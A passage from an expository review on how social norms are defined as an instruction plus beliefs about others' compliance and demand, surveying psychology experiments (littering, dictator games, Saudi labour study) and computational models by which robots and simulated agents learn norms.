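But the finding belongs to a line of research that has replicated poorly. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of experiments in which subtle cues were supposed to change people's thoughts, attitudes or behaviour. Of the 52 that independent teams had run, none produced a significant effect in the original direction, and the average effect was practically zero. That doesn't prove the library result wrong, but a difference of just over one decibel among 69 students is weak support for the objection. The objection doesn't depend on it, since nobody seriously doubts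 that people often keep quiet without deliberating.

A less famous part of the same paper favours the definition. Before the experiments, Aarts and Dijksterhuis asked 66 students how quiet they were in libraries, how quiet most people were, and how far people important to them thought one should be quiet. Only the last measure independently predicted the students' own quietness. That measure looks more like the expectation belief than the compliance belief, although the data are self-reports and "people important to me" are not the whole community.

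An experiment with young children makes the objection harder to answer. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds simple games with made-up names such as "daxing". In one version, the player used a bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. Then a puppet called Max said that he was going to dax too, and tipped the board up so that the block slid in. The three-year-olds protested, with remarks like "No! It does not go like this!" They rarely did so when an adult had presented both methods as equally good.

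In a second study, the three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks, and Max then used the blocks for ordinary building. The children protested if he had announced that he was going to play the game, but much less if he had said he'd rather build. So they were applying a rule in its context, not just preferring one action over the other. Two-year-olds showed a similar pattern in simpler games, but they protested mostly by telling Max what to do rather than by saying how the game goes.

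These children enforced the rule minutes after learning it from one adult. They had no evidence that a sufficient number of people in any community play daxing this way or insist on it.

One answer, given in *Developing an understanding of social norms and games*, is that the rules that define a game are different from social norms, so we can learn little from these experiments about how children come to understand norms. Someone who doesn't push the block with a bat isn't daxing, but a reader who takes a call at her desk is still using the library. Another answer is that children assume everyone does what one adult does. Preschoolers readily infer arbitrary rules from watching adults, as Grueneisen (2019) notes, and they object to violations in general terms, such as "That's not how it's done!" If a three-year-old assumes that this is how people dax, she has something like a compliance belief,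 even if her evidence for it is thin.

Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, gives an account that does not require such a belief. She distinguishes *implicit* processes, which are fast, automatic and common to many animals, from *explicit* ones, which are slower and represent what other people expect. In her view, implicit processes alone produce compliance and enforcement in early childhood, and explicit ones gain influence in middle childhood. For example, a young child may learn to give because she gets hugs for it. She may also punish someone unintentionally, by being less friendly when their unfamiliar behaviour makes her uncomfortable.

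Discomfort with the unfamiliar can't fully explain the results of the daxing experiments, because the children protested against building with blocks, which was the familiar action. Heyes could reply that they had learned to associate the word "dax" with particular movements and were bothered when the movements didn't match the word. That might explain the two-year-olds' protests, but it is a weaker explanation for three-year-olds who say how the game goes, because Heyes attributes statements about what one ought to do to explicit processes.

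Heyes also objects to defining norms as rules, because this assumes something psychologists are trying to find out, which is what goes on in the mind of someone who behaves normatively. The same objection applies to Malle and colleagues' definition, which combines an instruction with two beliefs. It would be serious if they claimed that all normative behaviour works this way. But they can say that they are defining one kind of mental state, and leave open, for experiments to test, how much of people's behaviour depends on it.

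The main reply to the objection is that people can believe something without consciously thinking about it. Someone who knows that the local library shuts at six doesn't think about this all day, but she still sets off at five. Similarly, a reader can keep quiet automatically and still believe that most readers keep quiet and insist that others do too. Bicchieri makes a similar point when she treats beliefs as dispositions. The recognition task is consistent with this view, because a little over a second is long enough to recall a stored answer but probably too short to work out what a whole community does and demands.

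The reply works better for adults than for two-year-olds, who may not be able to think about a sufficient number of people. It also risks making the definition too broad, because almost anyone who is asked can say that most people are quiet in libraries, including a person who is quiet purely out of habit. If being able to give the right answer were enough to count as having a stored belief, the belief requirement would make no difference and the definition would fit nearly everybody.

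The stored beliefs must therefore affect what people do, and the change-of-belief test checks whether they do. If a reader stays quiet because of her beliefs about others, she should start talking soon after she learns that the library now welcomes conversation. If she only associates bookshelves with silence, she will probably keep whispering for several visits, even if she can describe the new rules well.

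## Experiments that change beliefs about other people

Surveys are a poor way to run the change-of-belief test, because people's beliefs about others can match their own behavior for many reasons. People who wear coats in winter expect others to wear them too, but Bicchieri recalls in *Diagnosing Norms* that she kept hers on at Carnegie Mellon University when many computer science students walked through the snow in shorts and flip-flops. A researcher can ask people what they would do if others behaved differently, but Bicchieri considers it more precise to change what people believe about others and then watch what they do.

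### Litter in a car park

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) describes five experiments on littering. In the first, 139 hospital visitors returned to a multi-storey car park where the researchers had either cleaned the floor or scattered it with handbills, sweet wrappers, cigarette ends and paper cups. On the way to their cars, visitors met an accomplice who either dropped a handbill or walked past without dropping anything. Each visitor then found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper. There was no bin, so they could only take it with them or drop it.

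| Share of visitors who littered | Clean floor | Littered floor |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplice walked past | 14% | 32% |
| Accomplice dropped a handbill | 6% | 54% |

The floor was evidence of what other people did there, and the accomplice drew attention to it by dropping a handbill. If visitors had only been imitating the accomplice, they would have littered more on both floors. The pattern also counts against the idea that people litter a dirty floor because one more handbill does little harm. By that reasoning, visitors should have littered slightly more after the accomplice littered a clean floor, but they littered less.

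However, the fall from 14 to 6 per cent was too small to be statistically significant on its own. Cialdini and colleagues tried again with 358 visitors to an amusement park, who walked along a path with between 0 and 16 handbills on it. Littering was 18 per cent on a clean path, 10 per cent with one handbill on the ground, and about 40 per cent with eight or more. The dip at one handbill was again not significant. The dip was significant in a women's hall of residence, where they used a more noticeable piece of litter, a hollowed-out watermelon rind. Of 484 residents who found a flier in their mailboxes, 10.7 per cent littered when the floor was clean, 3.6 per cent when only the rind was there, and 26.7 per cent when there was litter everywhere.

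The dip in littering when people see a single piece of litter may not be reliable, though. FORRT's textbook chapter on social norms describes a replication by Bergquist and colleagues (2021) in which the state of the surroundings again affected littering, but even a single piece of litter could lead people to drop more. The main result is therefore better supported than the dip. This weakens the case against the rival explanations, imitation and concern about damage, because the dip was the result they could not explain.

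These three experiments mostly changed what people had reason to believe about compliance. The idea for changing the other belief came on a windy day during the first experiment, when the litter blew into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it there, and hardly anyone added to it. Cialdini and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 127 visitors, sometimes sweeping the litter into three large piles. When the accomplice dropped a handbill, 45 per cent of visitors littered among scattered rubbish but only 18 per cent littered near the piles. When the accomplice just walked past, the figures were 33 and 29 per cent.

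Both conditions had the same amount of rubbish, so visitors had similar evidence that people littered. The piles were evidence that somebody minded. But sweeping also left most of the floor clean, which may have discouraged some visitors from littering. Cialdini and colleagues also suggest that visitors may not have wanted to resemble someone who litters beside neat piles, because that person looks especially bad.

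The last experiment used no accomplice, only handbills left on cars outside a public library. Of the 259 drivers, 10 per cent of those whose handbill asked them not to litter dropped it. The share rose to 15 per cent for a handbill about recycling, 18 for turning off lights, 22 for voting, and 25 for visiting an art museum. This is good evidence that reminders work, but it doesn't test the expectation belief. No driver learned anything new about how many people object to litter, and "Please Do Not Litter" is itself an instruction.

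Cialdini and colleagues could not stop people in a car park to ask what they believed. They acknowledge that a single piece of litter might both show people that few others litter and remind them that others disapprove of it. If so, the experiments separate these two beliefs less cleanly than their design suggests.

### When deeds and opinions conflict

Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the Right Thing*, directly told people what others did and thought. They used a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another player who has no say. Some dictators learned that most people in an earlier session had been generous, and others that most had been selfish. Two more groups learned what earlier participants thought one *should* do, with one group given a generous version and the other a selfish one. Other groups received both kinds of information.

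The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both kinds of message influenced dictators' expectations and choices when the messages did not conflict. When one message pointed towards generosity and the other towards selfishness, only the message about what people had done had an effect. In these cases, dictators' beliefs about what others gave predicted what they gave themselves. Their beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect once Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for their beliefs about what others gave.

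This suggests that the compliance belief in the three-condition definition matters more than a critic of that condition would expect. That belief may even explain why the message about what one should do worked at all. A dictator who reads that most people favour generosity may infer that most people are generous. When she also reads, in a second message, that most people were selfish, she can no longer draw that inference, and the first message loses its effect.

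The beliefs that Bicchieri and Xiao measured could be a result of the dictators' choices, since a dictator who has already decided to keep the money may persuade herself that everybody else does too. The messages don't have this problem, because the experimenters chose who received which one. The lack of a significant effect for beliefs about others' opinions doesn't show that those beliefs had no effect.

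People may also favour whichever message saves them money. The encyclopedia describes a 2010 experiment in which Xiao and Bicchieri used a trust game, where an investor can send money to a trustee, who can then return some of it. Most trustees returned money when both players had started with the same amount. When the investor had started with twice as much, returning money would have increased the inequality, and most trustees kept it. Reciprocity now conflicted with equality, and trustees tended to follow the principle that paid them more. In the dictator game, a person who has just read that she ought to be generous can use news that others were selfish as a similar excuse. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation if news of others' generosity also outweighs the opinion that selfishness is fine.

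Other games show that beliefs about what people think can influence choices. Schram and Charness gave dictators advice from a group with no stake in the game, and the advice affected how much the dictators gave. Bicchieri and Chavez used an ultimatum game, in which the responder can reject the proposer's offer and leave both players with nothing. The proposer could split $10 equally, keep $8, or let a coin decide between those two divisions. Most players believed that a majority considered both the equal split and the coin fair. Proposers chose the coin most often when responders would know that they had used it. When responders couldn't tell whether an unequal offer came from the coin or from the proposer, the most common choice was to keep $8.

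These proposers seem to have cared about what others considered fair mainly when others could see whether they had complied. That might explain why the expectation belief had so little effect in the dictator game. The recipient in that game cannot object, refuse or tell anyone, so it is a weak test of how much others' demands matter.

Laboratory games leave out other parts of ordinary life too. The players are usually strangers, and it isn't obvious that they care what last week's participants did. Bicchieri uses the term *reference network* for the people whose conduct and opinions matter to a decision. A woman in Philadelphia who buys high heels to be fashionable probably does not care what women wear in New Orleans. Participants in most economic experiments on norms also decide alone, which most people don't do in ordinary life. *The Importance of Peers for Compliance with Norms of Fair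 Sharing* (2015) reports a dictator game with 850 participants in which the presence of peers strongly affected individuals' perceptions.

Experimenters also give participants information they might not have looked for. In Xiao and Bicchieri (2012), *Words or deeds*, most dictators looked at information about others when it was free, and they were as likely to choose to see what others had done as what others thought. More than 80 per cent were unwilling to pay even a very small cost for the information. A game can therefore show that a belief would affect someone's choice without showing that she would normally form that belief. This limitation matters less in places like a car park, where anyone can see the floor.

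### Being wrong about the neighbours

Outside the laboratory, researchers can sometimes correct people's existing beliefs about their own community. Psychologists call it *pluralistic ignorance* when people misjudge what others privately think, often because everyone hides the same opinion. In one survey described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all the landlords said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would.

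Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found the same kind of mistake among Princeton students in 1993. Students tended to be less comfortable with the drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. When students hide their doubts at a party, they give others more reason to think that nobody has any. In a later experiment, Christine Schroeder and Prentice had some new students discuss this misperception, while others discussed how to make their own decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the students who had discussed the misperception reported drinking less than the others. Self-reports of drinking are not the most reliable data, especially after a discussion about drinking, but both groups had such a discussion.

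The best-known field experiment of this kind concerns women's work in Saudi Arabia. J-PAL's summary of the study, *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*, explains that social norms required women to have the approval of a male guardian, typically a husband or father, before taking a job. In 2017, under 15 per cent of women and girls over 15 were in the labour market. A husband's belief about what other men would think could therefore decide whether his wife worked.

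*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment with 500 married men. The vast majority privately supported women working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed with them. The researchers corrected this belief for a randomly chosen group, then gave the men a chance to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. The men had to give something up to do this, so it was a better measure than asking them what they would do. Men in the corrected group were more willing to sign up. The 2018 version of the study reports that four months later, their wives were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

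The researchers also ran an experiment with women during recruitment for a local company. Women who learned how much support there really was tended to switch from temporary work at home to a job outside the home. The women were making their own decisions, so the effect wasn't limited to what husbands would allow.

If the instruction is "wives should not work outside the home", most couples were following it, and the men had good reason to believe so. The researchers corrected only the men's belief about what other men thought of women who worked, and the men's behaviour still changed. The norm in this community was only partly illusory, because people did follow the instruction even though most men did not support it. It resembles the library where every reader whispers for the sake of others who don't mind noise.

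The match with the expectation belief isn't perfect, because the definition is about what people demand of one another. A man who supports women working in general might still gossip about a neighbour whose wife takes a job. The correction may also have made men expect more wives to start working soon, which would change the compliance belief as well. Some men may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, so the real gap between private and perceived opinion could have been smaller.

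*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation among both men and women. But the pattern of answers was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family. A campaign that corrects beliefs about general support might therefore leave other obstacles in place, such as what people think their neighbours believe about working mothers.

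### Does a norm need both beliefs?

The results are evidence about whether the concept is useful, although no experiment can prove a definition wrong. There would be a very good reason to put the two beliefs in one definition if they only affected behaviour when a person held both, and a weaker reason if each affected behaviour without the other.

In this made-up example, 50 of 100 drivers would drop a handbill if they believed neither that others keep the car park clean nor that others demand it, and 10 would if they believed both. The table shows how many would litter if the reduction required both beliefs, if each belief contributed part of it, and if either belief alone were enough for all of it.

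| What the drivers believe | Both necessary | Each adds weight | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Others comply, but do not demand it | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Others demand it, but do not comply | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Others comply and demand it | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The car park experiments are closest to the middle column. Among visitors who saw the accomplice litter, 45 per cent littered when the rubbish was scattered and 18 per cent when it had been swept into piles. If both beliefs were necessary, sweeping should have made no difference, since the piles still showed that many people littered. In the earlier experiment, only 6 per cent littered on a clean floor, so seeing that others complied may have reduced littering further. But this compares two experiments, each with fewer than 60 people in the relevant conditions, and nobody measured what participants believed.

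The Saudi experiment counts only against the idea that either belief is enough on its own. Removing the belief that others demand an action should change behaviour if both beliefs are necessary, but also if each adds weight. Bicchieri and Xiao's results are harder to reconcile with the claim that both are necessary, because dictators responded to what others did even when the opinions they had read favoured the opposite choice.

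A defender of the definition could accept all this and say that it concerns behaviour, not norms. A dictator who gives because others gave, but doesn't think anyone requires it, is imitating them. A driver who keeps his handbill because of the piles, while believing that everyone litters, is respecting somebody's wishes. Neither has a norm representation, and nobody claimed that norms are the only social influence on behaviour.

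This reply works well for the dictator. People often copy others because, as Cialdini and colleagues put it, "it must be a sensible thing to do", and a definition of norms should exclude that kind of copying. The reply works less well for the driver. He has recognised that other people think littering is wrong and has acted on it, which is much of what we want a concept of norms to explain. His behaviour seems more impressive because other people are breaking the rule, and it seems no less normative.

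Some evidence suggests that people's own idea of a rule includes compliance, at least to a degree. *How descriptive norms shape reasoning about rules* reports an experiment in the United States and Belgium on official rules that conflict with what people usually do. What people usually did affected how far participants thought that violating the official rule really counted as breaking a rule. This supports including compliance in the definition as a matter of degree rather than as a pass-or-fail condition.

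A much larger recent project also treats beliefs about others as one influence among several. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports four series of online experiments with 14,034 participants and explains conformity by respect for rules, outside incentives, social expectations and concern for other people. In the basic experiments, 55 to 70 per cent of participants followed an arbitrary rule even though it cost them something. This suggests that an instruction can influence people without an established community behind it. Participants may still have expected others to follow the rule or to think it should be followed, so the researchers measured these two beliefs separately. They also measured how each person's conformity depended on each belief.

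The evidence favours a looser definition, in which a norm representation is an instruction together with a belief that others demand it. A belief that others comply strengthens the representation but isn't required. Without the belief about demand, only a shared habit would remain. The belief about demand doesn't always influence behaviour more, though. Beliefs about compliance mattered more among anonymous players in dictator games. But in Saudi Arabia, where husbands had to live among the people whose opinions they had misjudged, correcting their beliefs about those opinions was enough to change what they did.

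A better test would vary both beliefs at once, measure them, and take place somewhere people can object to what others do. For example, a car park could display one of four truthful signs, each based on a survey of a different group of its users. The sign would state whether most of the group take their litter home and whether most insist that others do. If drivers littered less only when the sign reported both majorities, the strict definition would have the support it currently lacks.

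## Computational models that store and learn norms

Few existing models store beliefs about whether people comply with a norm separately from beliefs about whether people expect compliance. The Saudi husbands changed their behavior when researchers corrected one of their beliefs about other people, and a robot could do the same only if it stored the two kinds of belief separately.

### Demand as a number

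Logicians call the operators for obligatory, forbidden and permissible actions *deontic operators*. Malle and colleagues suggested writing a norm as D(A, C), in which the operator D links the action A directly to the context C. They had first considered "if the context is C, then D applies to A", but in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. "If Anna is in the library, she must yell" would therefore be true whenever Anna was not in the library.

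In their model, D records how strongly people demand something. It can take any value from 0 to 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. "Frowned upon" might be 0.3 and "suggested" 0.6. A value further from 0.5 means a stronger demand, towards prohibition if it is below 0.5 and towards prescription if it is above.

Averages on this scale can mislead. If half the people in an office insist on keeping the kitchen window open and half on keeping it shut, the average for opening it is 0.5. A robot would treat opening the window as optional, although someone will object whatever it does.

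The same 2019 paper also describes a proposal by Malle for storing prevalence. The robot puts a confidence interval around its estimate of demand, and the width of the interval represents prevalence. The more people follow a rule, the narrower its interval.

This saves a number, but a wide interval could then mean either that people often break the norm or that the robot has little evidence about it. Suppose a library robot stores 0.1 for phone calls, with an interval from 0 to 0.4. It may have watched and questioned 500 users, nearly all of whom object to phone calls and half of whom make them, or it may be new and have met only four people. The new robot should ask around before it acts, whereas the experienced one has little left to find out, yet both have stored the same values. More evidence would make the problem worse, because a confidence interval normally shrinks as observations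 accumulate and would end up narrow even for a rule that half the users break.

Elsewhere in the paper, Malle and colleagues propose two separate estimates, which is a better design, and they keep both in their five-part format of 2020. They also allow each parameter its own uncertainty interval and suggest a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibitions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. The experienced robot could then store a demand of −0.8 and a prevalence of 0.5, both with narrow intervals, while the new robot's intervals would be wide.

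Recognising the context C is also difficult. A robot that required every item on a long list (shelves, desks, a checkout counter) would fail to recognise a library whose counter was closed for repairs. Malle and colleagues describe two alternatives. The robot could estimate the most likely context from everything it sees, then activate that context's norms. Or single features, such as a chair or somebody else's phone, could each activate their own norms, without the robot having to decide where it is. The second method is simpler, but it might lead a robot to whisper in a café that has books on its walls.

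### Learning from yes and no

In Sarathy and colleagues' *belief-theoretic norms*, the interval shows how well the evidence supports a norm, not how strict the norm is. If every user confirmed that the imaginary agent's library mildly discourages humming, that norm's interval would be as close to 1 as the interval for the ban on yelling.

The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for combining incomplete evidence. The lower end, α, is the weight of evidence for a claim. The upper end, β, is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. A learner with no evidence has the interval [0, 1], while one that knows people are evenly split has [0.5, 0.5]. A single probability would be 0.5 in both cases.

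The learner updates both ends of the interval after each piece of evidence:

new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × α given the evidence

new β = p₁ × old β + p₂ × β given the evidence

Here p₁ is the weight on what the learner already believes, p₂ is the weight on the new evidence, and they add up to 1. Suppose a robot asks three library users whether talking is allowed, and they answer yes, no and yes. The table uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and sets both conditional values to 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

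| Answer | α | β | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 | 0.8 |
| No | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Yes | 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.328 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84 | 0.512 |

Each answer cuts the width by a fifth whether or not the users agree, so three "yes" answers would also have left a width of 0.512. After 30 answers the width would be about 0.001 and the robot would seem almost certain, but one more "no" could still lower the whole interval by as much as 0.2. The algorithm lets a designer avoid this by changing the weights as answers come in.

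The order of the answers also matters, because recent answers count for more. The sequence "no, yes, yes" would have ended at [0.36, 0.872]. Giving recent answers more weight is useful where norms change. After five new answers, everything the robot learned earlier keeps only about a third of its weight.

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on the answers of 30 people from their recognition experiment, using six actions for the library and six for the jogging path. Four of the actions, including running, appeared in both sets, so the algorithm had to learn that the same action was acceptable in one place and not in the other, which it did. Its intervals narrowed around the share of people who had said yes, although it was never given that figure.

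In their other 2017 paper, Sarathy and colleagues simulated two agents that learned while moving from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in, while Agent 2 was unsure near the door and counted its observations there partly towards each room.

| Is this allowed? | People who said yes | Agent 1's interval | Agent 2's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the library | 100% | 0.63 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
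| Talking in the library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Using computers in the boardroom | No data | 0 to 1 | 0.13 to 0.99 |

Sarathy and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to people's imperfect agreement, but Agent 1's intervals don't support this. The intervals for reading and talking are both 0.37 wide, even though everyone agreed about reading and people were split about talking.

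Agent 2 is the more worrying case for anyone who wants to put a robot in a real building, because confusion about the context made it more confident and less accurate. It used some of its evidence twice, so its intervals are mostly narrower than Agent 1's. Its interval for talking in the library misses the true figure because everyone had said that talking was fine in the boardroom, and Agent 2 applied some of that evidence to the library.

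Sarathy and colleagues call each piece of evidence an *endorsement*. A user endorses the norm that reading is allowed by saying so or by being seen reading, and a sign can also be a source of endorsements. In the library where nearly everyone objects to phone calls and half the users make them, a robot that only asked people would conclude that the norm against calls almost certainly holds. A robot that only watched would be in doubt, and one that did both would end up somewhere in between. None of them could tell from its interval whether people broke the rule or didn't care about it, because endorsement merges the compliance belief with the expectation belief.

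Models based on salience have a similar problem. The simulated agents in *Punish and Voice* can gradually lose respect for a norm as they watch one another, but a single salience value does not record whether people have stopped complying with the norm or stopped insisting that others comply.

### Where the evidence comes from

Malle and colleagues sort the evidence for norms into four kinds. Suppose a robot arrives at a beach where people are queuing for ice cream and eating it.

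| Evidence | What the robot might notice at the stand | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A sign that reads "Queue here" | Most norms, because people seldom post them or say them aloud |
| Behaviour | Many people queue, and many eat ice cream | Which of the two is a norm, and any prohibition that everybody obeys |
| Costs and benefits | Queuing costs each customer time and helps those who came first, while eating is a pleasure | People's goals and the options they passed up, which nobody can see directly |
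| Disapproval | Customers scold a man who pushes in | Rules that nobody breaks while the robot is there |

Instructions are the most direct evidence, and they can inform beliefs about both prevalence and demand. "Everybody here is making a donation" describes prevalence, while calling the donation "suggested" or "required" indicates how strongly it is demanded. But instructions leave a lot out. For example, "Queue here" doesn't specify whether a customer who only wants a napkin has to wait behind twenty people.

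The third kind of evidence distinguishes the queue example from the ice cream example. It can mislead, however, because a girl may share her ice cream simply because she likes her friend. To use this evidence, a robot has to work out what people want and what else they could have done. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no algorithm could yet make full use of it.

An agent can also learn how strong a demand is from people's disapproval, but only after someone breaks the rule. A robot could push into a queue to see how people react, but its owners would not want it to experiment on customers.

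### Telling a norm from a taste

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Zhi-Xuan Tan and Desmond Ong describe how a learner might infer social norms by considering people's behaviour, desires and disapproval. They imagine a traveller in a foreign cafeteria who sees one diner carry a tray to the far end of the room, a second leave without returning one, and a third scold the second. The first diner may like returning trays, or a norm may require it.

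The traveller can use Bayes' rule, which tells her how far to revise a belief after seeing something:

P(norm | action) = P(action | norm) × P(norm) / P(action)

Suppose, using made-up figures, that she starts with a probability of 0.5 that a norm exists. She thinks a diner would return a tray with probability 0.8 if there were a norm and 0.2 if there were not, since returning it takes effort. Seeing one diner return a tray raises the probability of a norm to 0.8, and seeing another leave a tray behind lowers it to 0.5 again. If an onlooker would scold the offender with probability 0.3 under a norm and 0.03 otherwise, seeing the scolding raises the probability of a norm to 0.91.

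The same arithmetic explains why eating ice cream is poor evidence of a norm. If 90 per cent of people on the beach would eat ice cream anyway, and 95 per cent would under an ice-cream norm, seeing three people eat it raises the probability of the norm only from 50 to 54 per cent. Seeing three people return their trays raises the probability of a tray-returning norm from 50 to 98 per cent, because a shared norm is a far more likely explanation than three strangers each happening to like returning trays.

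Tan and Ong compared this kind of reasoning with the judgements of 200 Americans online. In one story, Bailey leaves a tray on the table while Casey watches, and Casey either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops a piece of crumpled paper in the street in front of Darcy. Some participants estimated the inputs to the calculation, such as how likely Bailey was to return the tray if there was a norm of returning trays but Bailey didn't want to. Others judged how likely the norm was after seeing what the characters did. Like the traveller, they found the norm less likely after a violation and more likely again after a reprimand.

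The model in which norms affect both what people want and what they do fitted these judgements closely, with correlations of 0.94 for the trays and 0.93 for the litter. Without desires, the correlations fell to 0.38 and 0.46. Without norms, the correlation fell to 0.77 for the litter but stayed at 0.94 for the trays. So only the litter story gives much reason to think that people need the idea of a norm, in addition to desires, to make sense of what they see. The models' inputs came from other participants, so the good fit suggests that people's judgements are consistent with one another, but it does not show how a newcomer would arrive at figures like 0.8 and 0.2.

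In Tan and Ong's model, a norm is a single item that either exists or doesn't, and the researchers named it in advance. Scolding counts as evidence for it. The learner estimates the probability that the norm exists, but not how many people follow it or insist on it. Tan and Ong deliberately leave out what people commonly do because, they argue, a learner can observe that directly.

### Assuming that others follow the rules

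Tan later extended the approach to groups of learners. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, put agents in a simulated world with apple trees, private territories and a river that gradually fills with dirt, which makes the apples grow back more slowly if nobody cleans it. One possible rule forbids taking apples from someone else's territory. Another requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river once it is more than 30 per cent polluted.

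For every possible rule, each agent stores the probability that the agents as a group comply with it at least 1 − ε of the time, where ε is the share of violations that the rule can survive. If ε is 0.1, compliance must reach 90 per cent. This is a compliance belief with an explicit sufficiency threshold, although the threshold applies to occasions and not to people. If one agent in ten always breaks the rule, compliance falls as much as it would if all ten broke it a tenth of the time.

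An agent then subtracts the expected cost of a violation from the reward for an action:

value of an action = reward − probability of the rule × cost of breaking it

If a neighbour's apple is worth 1 and breaking the rule carries a penalty of 5, an agent that gives the rule a probability of 0.4 values taking the apple at −1 and leaves it alone. At a probability of 0.1, the agent values taking the apple at 0.5 and takes it. Planning with every possible set of rules would take too much computation, so the agents in the experiments used shortcuts. Some obeyed any rule whose probability passed a threshold. Others drew a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, obeyed those for ten steps and then drew again.

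In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five of 68 possible rules. It learned most of the five within 300 steps. Earlier agents that learned norms from rewards alone needed millions of steps.

By the end, the newcomer had learned 83 per cent of the real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it believed in were real. For instance, some newcomers concluded that agents must not move while the river was more than 55 per cent polluted. No agent had ever done so, because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. This is an illusory norm, though the newcomers inferred it sensibly from what they saw.

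The newcomer made the opposite mistake about a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, giving this rule a probability of only 0.4 even after 300 steps. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed to catch up in time. The newcomer couldn't tell a farmer who was trying to comply from one who had no such duty, and the 2019 definition of norm compliance depends on that difference.

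Two further experiments dropped the permanent group of experts. In one, six agents died and were replaced in turn by newcomers. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations mostly died out, even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each obligation applied to only one role, so a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch, and agents tended to abandon a long task whenever they drew a new set of rules. In the other experiment, three learners began with no shared rules. They tried out rules they only partly believed in, took one another's behaviour as evidence, and eventually agreed on some rules, many of them pointless. Their beliefs about compliance became true because they acted on them.

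But no agent in these experiments demanded anything of another. By the three conditions, the agents have a shared habit and a penalty for breaking it that the designers built in. Oldenburg and Tan left out sanctions to study how agents learn the content of rules separately from why they obey them. They note that others could add sanctions to the model, both as evidence of what the rules are and as a motive to obey them.

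Adding the expectation belief would be harder because, to keep the calculation manageable, each agent assumes that all the others already know the rules for certain and does not model what they believe. Such an agent cannot represent a group whose members all follow a rule because each thinks the others insist on it. From observing the Saudi husbands, for example, it could learn only that their wives stay at home.

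### Compliance without a stored norm

An agent can learn to behave as a norm requires without starting with any concept of a norm. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained neural networks by reinforcement learning. Eight agents at a time collected berries in a simple world, where each berry was worth 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate one, its later berries were worth only 1 point. The delay made it hard for agents to learn which berry had caused the drop.

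In one version of the world, pink berries were taboo. Eating one marked an agent with a change of colour that only the other agents could see. Any agent could zap another, and the victim always lost 35 points. The attacker gained 15 points if the victim was marked and lost 20 if it was not. The agents first learned to zap marked agents, then learned to avoid pink berries. They did better overall than agents in a world without the taboo, despite the points they lost to punishment. They did better still when a harmless berry was also taboo, because the extra violations gave them more practice at punishing.

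The rule about which berries are taboo is in the program that runs the world. The agents behave like a community with a norm, but they only see pixels and receive points. An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), describes them as lacking "any 'mental' models of rules, violations, or punishment". Training might still produce something inside the network that works like a representation of the taboo. Avoiding the berries is no evidence either way, because an agent would avoid them just as well if it had only learned that pink squares tend to precede a large loss.

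If the taboo on the harmless berry ended, nobody could tell these agents, so they would keep avoiding the berry until some of them happened to eat it without consequence. An agent that stored the instruction and its beliefs about the others could change its behaviour as soon as it was told.

*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a related concern about using a collection of texts, such as children's stories, to steer robots towards normal behaviour. Stories from 20 or even 10 years ago may contain ideas about parenting that people have since dropped, and the robot could perpetuate them. If it stored the share of people who follow each norm, it would at least have a figure it could update as norms change.

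### Robots with teachers

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, taught robots explicit rules about property. If a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot can learn that the mug belongs to Casey and that it must leave the mug alone for that reason. From a few such remarks, it may generalise to a rule, such as never throwing away anything that has an owner.

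The robot stores its rules in a readable form and applies them to uncertain facts. If it assigns a 75 per cent probability to a wallet belonging to somebody, it gives the ban on throwing the wallet away a value of 0.75. It then leaves the wallet or throws it away, depending on how cautious its user has told it to be. If it has the rule stored and somebody stops it from throwing an object away, it can also infer that the object probably has an owner. It looks for new rules only when more than a tenth of the instructions it has received conflict with its existing rules.

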